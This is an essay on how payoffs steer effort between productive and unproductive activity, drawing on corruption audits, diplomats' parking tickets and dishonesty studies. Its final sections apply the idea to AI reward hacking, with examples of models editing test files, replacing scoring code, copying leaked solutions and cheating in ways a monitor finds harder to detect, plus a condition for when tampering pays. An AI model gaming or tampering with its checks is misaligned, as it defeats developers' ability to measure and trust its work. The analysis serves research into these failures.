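Because people usually study for a degree before their career begins, data on degrees are useful for testing whether young people respond to changes in what careers offer, especially when comparing the same fields of study before and after a reform. They are much less useful for measuring rent-seeking, since a lawyer's work can be productive and an engineer may work for a construction firm that gets its contracts through political connections.

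The mistakes may also vary with the quality of institutions. Suppose a tenth of graduates in each of two countries study law. In the first country, 80 per cent of lawyers enforce contracts and the rest help clients seize other people's property. In the second, those proportions are reversed, so the share of lawyers engaged in seizure is four times as high. A regression across both countries would average the effects of two opposite activities.

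Lawsuits are closer to the activity Baumol had in mind, but their number can rise for good reasons. If a country replaces corrupt judges with honest ones, people who used to accept being cheated may start to sue. A count of lawsuits would then suggest that rent-seeking had increased, even as theft and fraud were becoming less profitable. A researcher would need to read the cases, or study a rule that discourages only weak claims, to tell useful suits from harmful ones.

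Patents at least record that somebody invented something. Patent counts are better for following one industry over time than for comparing places, because some industries patent far more than others. Sobel had to treat Idaho as a special case because one maker of memory chips in Boise held so many patents. Most patents also contribute little, as the citation counts behind Jaimovich and Rebelo's model show. And a patent is a legal privilege that creates a rent. A firm can use one patent to recover the cost of an invention, or buy a hundred to threaten competitors with lawsuits, and the count includes patents used either way.

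Records that follow individuals from school into work, like those used in the French and Swedish studies of finance, can show whether the people who entered an occupation were more able than those who stayed out. But the only return they record is each person's pay, which is the private return. To test whether talent is in the wrong place, researchers also need the social return, which they have to estimate separately for each kind of work.

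## What happens when payoffs change, and how far motives matter

If students in countries with weak courts choose law over science, the courts may have influenced their choice, or students there may have different motives. To separate the effects of payoffs and motives, researchers need cases in which payoffs changed while the people stayed largely the same, or in which different people faced the same payoffs. The best cases concern corruption and petty cheating, because sand missing from a road is easier to measure than rent-seeking in a whole economy.

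### Audits of village roads

In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia, were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about 8,800 dollars from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by billing the project for sand that never arrived, or for work their neighbours had done for free.

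The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used a lottery among subdistricts to pick 283 villages and told them that the agency would certainly audit their projects. The villages learned this after receiving their grants but before building began, so the threat could not affect which road they chose or how much money they got.

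Engineers later dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads, from which nobody stole anything, to measure normal losses.

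About 19 per cent of reported spending was missing in villages that had heard they would certainly be audited, compared with about 28 per cent in villages that had not. Olken puts the effect at about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third of the missing money. Its size is uncertain, because one way of adjusting for differences between areas cuts the estimate for roads to under 5 points. The threat of an audit does not seem to have worked by bringing in more competent builders, because they would also have improved cheap features such as the shape of the stones, and these did not change.

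Much money still disappeared even when an audit was certain, perhaps because punishment was not. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so village officials had more reason to fear the public meeting at which the auditors read out their findings. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head had to seek re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6 per cent of spending went missing there.

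Brazil's federal government also chooses municipalities at random and audits how they spend federal money. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. The reduction was much smaller than in Java, where a fall of 8 percentage points was almost a third of the total. One likely reason is that the Javanese villagers knew the auditors were coming, while a Brazilian mayor who had already been audited faced only a chance of another audit.

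Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. That conclusion comes from a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the 8 per cent figure. If it is right, Brazilian mayors responded mainly to threats such as prosecution, while village heads in Java seem to have worried more about voters.

### Closing one route

The auditors in Java checked the accounts and the building site, but not whether the workers were related to the people in charge. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was 14 points. The effects are large, since only 30 per cent of the households surveyed had anyone working on the road for pay.

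Olken suggests that officials who could no longer steal as much turned to hiring relatives, a less attractive way of profiting from the project. But officials who feared an audit might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. If so, they should also have hired more villagers with many social ties, who have a reputation to protect, and Olken found no clear sign of this. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence for his explanation suggestive but not definitive.

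Another part of the experiment tried to widen attendance at the village meetings where the building team had to account for the money. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, so the village head could fill the room with his supporters. Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations in some villages, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. The share of labour spending that went missing fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. Missing materials did not fall, and because materials made up most of the cost, the total loss hardly changed.

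Workers had a strong reason to attend and ask about wages, because a man could demand the money if the team had billed the project for his unpaid work. Villagers had less reason to ask about missing sand, which only made the road slightly worse for each of them. Stigler saw the same imbalance in regulation, where an industry defends a large gain and the public ignores a small loss. Some estimates suggest that theft moved from wages to materials, especially in audited villages, but the shift could be due to chance.

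Whether a reform still helps after such displacement depends on how much harm the replacement scheme does. Suppose an official has time for only one scheme. He can gain 30 by skimming materials, which costs the village 40 because the road soon washes away, or gain 10 by hiring a slow cousin, which costs the village 5. An audit cuts his expected gain from skimming to 8, so he hires the cousin, and the village is 35 better off. But if his next-best scheme were to buy bad cement from a friend, and a bridge then collapsed at a cost of 60, the same audit would leave the village 20 worse off.

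| | Official's gain without an audit | Official's gain with an audit | Cost to the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming materials | 30 | 8 | 40 |
| Hiring a cousin | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Buying bad cement | 10 | 10 | 60 |

In Java the audits probably did more good than harm, because a relative on the payroll at least does some work, while missing gravel does nothing for the road. But anyone who looked only at what the auditors checked would have missed the extra relatives and overestimated the benefit.

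### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could leave parking tickets unpaid because immunity protected them from punishment. In about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, totaling over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared diplomats from 149 countries. Most of the missions were within a mile of the UN, so their staff had similar trouble finding a parking space.

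Diplomats from every country could ignore parking tickets without legal penalty, but those from Britain, Sweden and Japan left practically none unpaid, while Egypt's left 141 a year each. Legal penalties therefore can't explain the difference. Diplomats tended to leave more tickets unpaid if they came from countries that business people and other experts considered corrupt. Fisman and Miguel estimate that, allowing for the size of the mission, going from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's reduces unpaid tickets by about 80 per cent.

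The relationship has many exceptions. Kuwait's diplomats were the worst offenders, at 249 tickets a year each, although Kuwait scored as less corrupt than average. Colombia scored badly, but its 16 diplomats left no tickets unpaid. Some diplomats may also have behaved well because they feared punishment by their own foreign ministry, which would be a payoff rather than a motive. Fisman and Miguel found no sign that diplomats with many early tickets went home sooner, and a former city official told them that missions rarely punished anyone for parking violations. Fisman and Miguel accept that neither point is conclusive.

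In October 2002 the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimate that violations fell by more than 98 per cent. Violations had already dropped after the attacks of September 2001, so simply comparing them before and after the new rule slightly exaggerates its effect, but the fall in late 2002 was very sharp.

| Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
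|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Home-country corruption still predicted roughly the same proportional differences after the change, although that estimate is imprecise. But the absolute differences were too small to matter much. If one mission's diplomats leave 50 tickets each unpaid and another's leave 10, the gap is 40. If both numbers fall by 98 per cent, the first mission still has five times as many, but the gap is only 0.8. Similarly, in the earlier example of two towns, motives explained the whole difference in how many engineers sued, but a court fee stopped all of them.

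Diplomats who faced the same lack of punishment behaved very differently, so motives do affect behaviour. The claim that payoffs have large effects still holds. The claim that motives matter most where enforcement is weak also holds, but only for the number of offences, not the ratio between groups. Baumol held people's goals fixed because governments are bad at changing them. New York's experience supports him, since the city could not have made thousands of foreign officials more honest but could take away their number plates.

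Motives may also have changed. Before the crackdown, diplomats left more tickets unpaid the longer they had been in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from less corrupt countries. They may have learned from experience or from colleagues that offenders went unpunished. If so, a lack of penalties can weaken scruples within a single posting, much faster than the generational changes in esteem that Acemoglu described. But the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel followed the same diplomats over time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of the study.

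### A fine that made parents later

A penalty can also weaken the motive that kept people from doing something. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 3 dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

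The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Suppose a mother values another half hour at work at 25, and her guilt about being late counts for 30 against it. She comes on time. If a fine of 10 reduces her guilt to 5, the total against staying is only 15, so she stays at work. A fine of 40 would bring her back on time even if she felt no guilt.

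Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. Parents may not have known what a centre would do if they were often late, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. Both explanations fit the continued lateness after the fine ended, because parents could not easily forget what they had learned.

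One experiment in ten centres cannot show how often fines have this effect. The penalties in Java and New York reduced the behaviour they targeted, and losing a car's diplomatic plates is much worse than paying 3 dollars. The result is best taken as a warning about small penalties for things most people already avoid out of decency or uncertainty. It also shows that a government cannot always predict a new rule's effect by adding its penalty to the existing payoffs, because the rule may change how people feel about the act or what they expect to happen.

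### Who wants a government job

Payoffs can also affect which people enter an occupation. If officials can collect large bribes, government posts may attract people who don't mind taking them. Hanna and Wang (2014) tested this in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* with 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, with pay rising from half a rupee for a reported one to three rupees for a six.

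Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest student's total should be about 147 points, and the median student reported 164. About a third reported totals so high that an honest person would reach them only about once in a hundred attempts. The students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job.

To test whether cheating at dice is related to corruption at work, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize instead of money. Inspectors had already made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over about two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent, that is, to collect pay for days they had not worked. The link is modest, but it suggests that the game measures something that also affects how people behave in their jobs.

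The opposite pattern appeared in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, studied 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number, saw the result of a die roll on a screen, and then reported whether the guess had been right. They did this 40 times and earned 2 kroner for each correct guess. An honest player should be right one time in six, so the researchers estimated how often each student cheated as

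cheat rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses out of 40 would have a cheat rate of 40 per cent. Students who ranked public administration among their two favourite careers cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others. All the students faced the same payoffs and could lie safely, yet between 14 and 17 per cent hardly cheated, while 17 to 23 per cent cheated almost every time.

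Later work supports the Danish result. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* reports a dice game with 441 prospective public employees in Denmark, in which people with a stronger motivation to serve the public cheated much less. Evidence from other countries is mixed. Hanna and Wang cite a study of 74 students in India whose results matched theirs, and one of 60 students in Indonesia that found no link between corrupt behavior in a game and wanting a government job. The Indonesian students were told that the game was about corruption, which may have led some of them to behave better than usual.

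The contrast between India and Denmark fits the idea that different payoffs attract different people. In India, where corruption is common, a government post may attract people who expect to add bribes to their salary. Danish officials also have chances to take bribes, but they rarely do, and they usually earn less than they would in a private firm. Government work in Denmark therefore appeals less to people who care mainly about money, who also cheated more in the game. When Barfort and colleagues accounted for how much students gave to charity and how much they cared about wages, the link between honesty and wanting a public career shrank by 30 per cent. But India and Denmark differ in many ways besides payoffs, and both studies asked students which jobs they wanted, not which jobs they later took.

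Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at nine different pay gaps. As public pay rose, more of the dishonest students chose the public job. Raising officials' salaries could therefore make Denmark's public service less honest, even if no individual official became more willing to cheat. In India, where bribes already attract dishonest applicants, higher salaries might instead bring in honest people who now choose private firms.

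## What the theory predicts for an AI system that can tamper with its score

The students in Bangalore and Copenhagen could raise their pay by misreporting their results in a private game. An AI system is in a similar position if it can influence the score its developers use to train or test it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system tries actions and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. Developers choose a score they expect to rise as the system gets better at a task, but the system may also find ways to score well without doing the task.

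Baumol's terms fit this situation fairly well.

| In an economy | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| What an activity pays the person doing it | The score |
| Productive enterprise | Doing the intended task |
| Unproductive enterprise | Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task |
| Changing the rules | Tampering, which means altering the scoring process itself |

Suppose engineers score a programming system by running ten tests on its code. The system can write a program that works. It can also write one that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected answers, which earns the same score but is useless for any other input. Or it can edit the test file so that every program passes. Memorising the answers and editing the file are both reward hacking, but only editing the file is tampering. Memorising the answers is like the property developer's passing off a sixth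 storey as a roof garden. Editing the file is more like getting the height limit raised, except that the system doesn't have to persuade a council.

### Why scores leave room for hacking

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a score to a contract. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and a court could not verify some of the terms they would like to include. Designers of scores face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect scores to differ routinely from what people value. In one of their examples, OpenAI scored a system by the points it collected in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled the targets that gave points without finishing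 the race.

Economists have studied the human version of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when a job has several duties, incentive pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try to hit one when another play would help the team more.

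Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between test practice and discussion. An hour of practice adds 2 to her pupils' test score and 1 to what they learn. An hour of discussion adds nothing to the score and 3 to what they learn. On a fixed salary she spends five hours on each, so the score rises by 10 and learning by 20. If the school pays her for the test score, she spends all ten hours on practice. The score then rises by 20, but learning rises by only 10.

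Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some duties well. The harder one duty is to measure, the less reason the employer has to reward performance on other duties that compete with it for the worker's time.

A fixed wage has no good equivalent in reinforcement learning. A salaried teacher still teaches, but if every action earns the same score, training cannot favour one action over another. But developers can reduce the weight on what they measure well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can affect its behaviour.

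Employers can also restrict competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to do the job. A similar restriction for the programming system would be to make the test file read-only.

Human workers sometimes tamper with a measure as well as neglecting what it leaves out. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Teaching to the test at least teaches the material it covers, but handing out the answers makes the test useless as a measure.

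### Altering the scoring process

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when a system can gain by interfering with its own score. In the paper's account, a system can change either the reward function, which is the rule that computes the score, or the information the rule receives. The boat that circled its targets did neither, so the paper would classify its behaviour as gaming. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable system might use it to set its score directly.

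Their main example is a grid on which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its score is

score = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The system scores a points for each diamond it brings in and b points for each rock. The user wants diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The values start out swapped, and the user corrects them if the system passes the user's square. The system can also change either value itself by stepping on a particular square. With the correct values, bringing in one diamond scores 1. If the system sets both values to 1, bringing in one diamond and one rock scores 2. The highest-scoring plan is therefore to tamper with the values and then collect all the diamonds and rocks.

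Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove this incentive without any penalty. In one, the system evaluates each possible future with its current reward function, so changing the function brings no gain. Similarly, the engineers would gain nothing from abolishing the court fee if the old fee still applied to them. But one version of this design takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks, like rent-seekers who block a reform to protect their payoffs. Another version plans as if its reward function would never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up with the correct values and collects diamonds.

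These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, if people can see a system's reward function, the system might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also stress that their diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists. The incentive matters mainly for systems capable enough to exploit it, and the researchers thought most systems of the time were not.

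### When tampering pays

Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. Let h be the system's chance of completing the task honestly and m its chance of getting the full score by tampering. A check detects tampering with probability d, whether or not the tampering worked, and subtracts a penalty F. Tampering then pays better than honest work when

m − d × F > h

The table assumes a detection rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, so tampering costs 0.2 on average.

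| | Honest success (h) | Tampering success (m) | Tampering after the expected penalty | Higher-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, hard task | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.15 | Do the task |
| Stronger system, hard task | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Tamper |
| Stronger system, easy task | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Do the task |

If each system makes the higher-scoring choice, the weak one completes the hard task 30 per cent of the time and the stronger one never does, although it would succeed twice as often if it tried. A system's score is the private return, and the finished task is the social return. For honest work to score higher than tampering for the stronger system, the developers would have to raise the expected penalty above 0.30. They could detect more than 30 per cent of tampering without changing the penalty, or keep the detection rate at 20 per cent and set the penalty above 1.5.

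The condition assumes that a system chooses between honest work and tampering, but it may be able to attempt the task first and tamper only if it fails. For example, it might edit the tests after finding that its program does not pass them. Tampering as a fallback raises the expected payoff whenever m is greater than d × F, however good the system is at the task. The stronger system would then average 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88 on the hard task, more than from either honest work alone or tampering from the start. It would tamper on 40 per cent of hard tasks and 2 per cent of easy ones.

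### What the condition predicts

Reward hacking should be most common where tasks are hard and checks are weak. This holds in both versions of the example, though the fallback version predicts a little hacking on easy tasks too.

Greater capability should make tampering more common only if skill at tampering grows faster than skill at the task. Suppose a later version of the stronger system completes the hard task 95 per cent of the time and tampers successfully 99 per cent of the time. With the same checks, tampering is worth 0.79 and doing the task is worth 0.95, so the system does the task. This resembles the 1991 growth model, in which the most able people choose the activity where rewards rise faster with ability.

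A more capable system may also be better at hiding what it does. If its chance of detection fell from 0.2 to 0.02, tampering would be worth 0.97, again more than honest work. Developers also tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, which keeps the chance of honest success down. When a system tampers only as a fallback, greater capability can make tampering worthwhile but also leaves fewer failures to cover up. The theory therefore makes no general prediction about whether more capable systems will tamper more.

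Blocking one exploit may shift effort to another. Suppose that, after expected penalties, editing the test file is worth 0.70, memorising the answers is worth 0.65, and honest work is worth 0.60. If the developers lock the file, memorising becomes the best choice, and they must block both exploits to make honest work the best choice. If memorising were worth only 0.55, locking the file would be enough. Developers who counted only edited files would report complete success in both cases. In the first case they would miss the shift to memorising, which is like the shift towards hiring relatives in Java.

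Researchers can test these predictions if they measure the payoffs separately from the behaviour they want to explain. They can estimate h by giving the system the task with every known exploit closed, and m by instructing it to tamper. Developers can also run a controlled experiment, which Baumol could not do with Roman history, by training two copies of a system on the same tasks, one with the test file locked and one with it open. If hacking were as common on easy tasks as on hard ones, or if better checks during training did not reduce it, the condition would predict hacking poorly.

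### Does a system have to pursue its score?

The condition seems to describe a system that compares two options and picks the one with the higher expected score. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce such a system. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting a high score without doing the task to doing the task without getting the score.

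In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes in the robot that led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may later be able to predict that it would have a similar effect if it pressed the button itself. But its training has never strengthened acting on that prediction, so it has no particular reason to press the button. Turner adds that an intelligent robot that aimed to put rubbish away would avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot stop putting rubbish away.

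Training does select systems with high scores, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high score. If a system scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking the score, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care about that above all.

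This is a good argument against assuming that training must create a system whose main aim is its score. But Turner limits the argument to a particular family of training methods, and he had not yet analysed what happens when developers start from a language model already trained on text. Such a model has usually processed many descriptions of tests and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so training may have more score-related behaviour to strengthen.

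The predictions can hold even if the system does not pursue its score. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He was responding to economists' common assumption that firms maximise profit, which no firm can foresee enough to do.

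He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though no traveller planned around the petrol stations. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveller changing course. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The average firm will then use less labour even if no manager responds to the rise.

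Training can favour tampering in the same way. Suppose a system at first tampers in 1 per cent of its attempts, for reasons unrelated to its score, and otherwise does the task. As in the example of the stronger system, tampering earns 0.70 on average and honest work 0.60. In a simplified training process, each round changes how common a behaviour is in proportion to its average score. The ratio of tampering to honest work is then multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17, each round. After 30 rounds, tampering is more common than honest work.

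Better checks can reverse this without changing what the system aims at. If they cut the average score from tampering to 0.50, tampering becomes rarer with every round. Baumol thought the Monopolies Act of 1624 might have worked the same way, by making more rent-seekers fail.

A system that pursues its score and one that has learned a rewarded habit can behave alike during training, but they should differ when conditions change. If developers add a check after training that makes tampering fail, a system that pursues its score should stop tampering once it has information about the check. A system with a habit may continue, because only further training would weaken the habit. If a new exploit appears, a system that pursues its score should use it as soon as it recognises the opportunity, while a system with a habit should use it only if it resembles one that was rewarded during training.

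### Behaviour that nobody tries

Selection can only favour behaviour that occurs. In the simplified training process, a system that never tries tampering will not learn to tamper, even after a million rounds, however much tampering would have raised its score. Alchian saw the same limit in markets, writing that "What really counts is the various actions actually tried". How common a practice becomes depends on both how likely someone is to try it and how well it survives once tried, so a practice that would survive well can still be rare because few people try it.

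Turner also points out that some mathematical results guarantee that a learning system will eventually find the highest-scoring behaviour, but only if it tries every action. A real system that did this would soon destroy itself, so these results do not show that it will discover how to seize its own reward button.

Tampering that takes many unusual steps is especially unlikely to appear by accident. If it took five steps, and the system tried each one once in 100 opportunities, it would complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. Completing some of the steps may not lead the system to the rest. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. If a half-finished change to the test file makes every test fail, training will discourage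 that change before the system reaches the version that works.

A system that can read the test file and plan ahead does not have to find all five steps by chance. Greater capability can therefore make tampering more likely to be tried, as well as more likely to succeed. The condition covers only the chance of success. If no tampering is observed, it may not be worthwhile, or the system may not have tried it yet.

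### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Developers control almost the whole payoff structure that a system faces in training, whereas a government can tax a business but cannot easily change how much people admire those who run it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human workers have their own interests, so employers have to pay them to put the employer's interests first. An AI system has the goal its designer gives it, but they add that a conflict of interest can still arise once training begins, because the stated score may differ from what the designer wanted.

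Human contracts also include unwritten terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her way. She walks around it because breaking it might mean paying for it, losing her job or feeling guilty. A robot whose score counts only boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need some way of consulting the laws and customs that fill these gaps for people. Without one, a system's payoffs may leave out the disgrace that Baumol counted among the costs of an activity. A system that follows only its score also lacks the restraint of the Danish students who hardly cheated even though they had nothing to fear from a check.

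Copies of an AI system also share its dispositions, so thousands of them may all use the same exploit. People differ in talents and scruples, so when the rewards for lawsuits rise, some sue and others keep building pumps. Crowding limited the raiders because they competed for the same farmers' crops, but it doesn't limit the copies, because one copy's edited test file usually takes nothing from another copy's score. But if developers succeed in training a system not to use an exploit, the change carries over to every copy they make afterwards.

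The last difference is that developers can alter an AI system's motives in a single training run. Baumol's practical reason for holding goals fixed was that governments cannot easily change them, and that reason is much weaker for AI. Developers might train a system to leave test files alone even when editing them would raise its score. But they often have to do this by scoring behaviour too. If raters score a system on how honest its answers seem, training will equally favour a system that is honest and one that only seems honest to the raters, unless some check can distinguish them.

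## What experiments on AI systems show

In early experiments, researchers wrote the faulty scores themselves. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt designed nine across four environments for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). A score for a traffic system, for example, can give the wrong relative weights to commuting time and to acceleration, which affects emissions. They trained systems on each score and measured how well those systems met the true objective. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly as the models got larger. In 2024 Carson Denison and co-authors trained a language model on a series of simpler exploits and found that, in rare cases, it went on to alter its own reward.

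Newer models also exploit scores that their designers tried to protect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, designed a set of tasks to resist cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on tasks from this set. One task was to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring code had already calculated. On another, it replaced the scoring code with a version that always gave full marks.

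### Hard tasks and weak checks

According to the tampering condition, hacking should be most common where honest work is likely to fail and checks are weak. METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks in software development and AI research, and found hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST and about 30 per cent on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to get round and may also give the model the idea of doing so.

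METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software around the model differed. Its staff also read every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where they had already seen hacking, but on HCAST they relied on another AI model to flag suspicious runs. Part of the gap may therefore come from closer inspection of the RE-Bench runs.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then told models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in a version based on SWE-bench, where a model repairs software with many files, but only 2.9 per cent in a version based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems. Honest success was impossible in both versions, so the chance of achieving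 it cannot explain the gap. Greater opportunity to cheat probably explains much of it, since the models had several tools for the first kind of task and none for the second.

Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful hacking almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. This is better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks because the models and tasks stayed the same. But a model can hardly match a wrong answer in a test it can't see, so the result shows only that removing the opportunity to hack reduces hacking. The experiment attached no penalty to getting caught, so it did not test whether the risk of a penalty affects what models do.

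When models could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed, their average hacking rate on one set of impossible tasks rose slightly, from 33 to 38 per cent. Some models apparently hacked only after other attempts had failed, which fits the idea that models tamper as a fallback.

Evidence from solvable tasks supports the same conclusion. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty tasks, and more models tended to attempt hacks on the harder tasks. It measured difficulty by how much scores varied between runs, which identifies tasks near the limit of what models can do but would miss a task that every model always fails.

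*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports a result that seems to contradict the prediction. Its judges classified 57.1 per cent of final solutions as reward hacking, but only 16.3 per cent of those on a task whose data contained no pattern to learn, where honest work could do no better than chance. A broader definition of reward hacking would have produced a higher rate on that task. Agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate solutions, but the judges were told not to count this unless the leaked answers affected the submitted solution.

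Overall, the experiments support the prediction about weak checks, at least where a check removes the opportunity to hack. They also support the prediction about hard tasks, but less firmly, because few of them varied only the task's difficulty.

### Closing one exploit

Zhong and colleagues also let models read the tests but not change them. This worked well against hacking by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which still worked, such as writing a program that recognises a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass.

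Opus 4.1 hacked less, even though honest work still earned nothing and a model that simply chose whatever scored highest should have switched to another exploit. This suggests that Opus 4.1 was worse at the other exploits or had learned a habit of relying on one in particular.

Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI found a clearer case of displacement in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They audited 3,810 runs in which an AI agent had passed its task. In many of the hacks they found, the agent had copied a solution that the benchmark's designers had left accessible, often in the software's version history. On one task, the researchers blocked that route and confirmed that the recorded exploit now failed. When they ran the task afresh, one of seven attempts read the protected material from a second copy elsewhere in the system. After they removed that copy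 too, no further attempt reached the material.

Testing the repairs by repeating the old exploit would have suggested that they had succeeded completely. But Luo and colleagues repaired only three tasks, so their work shows that displacement can happen, not how often it does. On another repaired task, three models each made three honest attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. Closing an exploit can therefore lower scores without making models worse at the task.

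Training against detected hacking may cause a similar shift. METR cites OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. METR therefore suggests that developers use detected hacks to repair the scoring code rather than to penalize the model.

### More capable models

The condition does not imply that more capable models generally hack more or less, and the data show both patterns. Luo and colleagues compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. They counted a task if any passing attempt involved confirmed hacking.

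| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed hacking | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

These figures cover only tasks that the models passed, so a task drops out of the comparison if a model stops hacking it and fails it instead. This explains little of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had hacked 67 per cent of the 36 tasks that remained. The runs also differed in how easily models could reach old records or the internet, which is a more serious problem. Luo and colleagues therefore do not credit the falls to better training, and differences in access may also explain part of the earlier rises.

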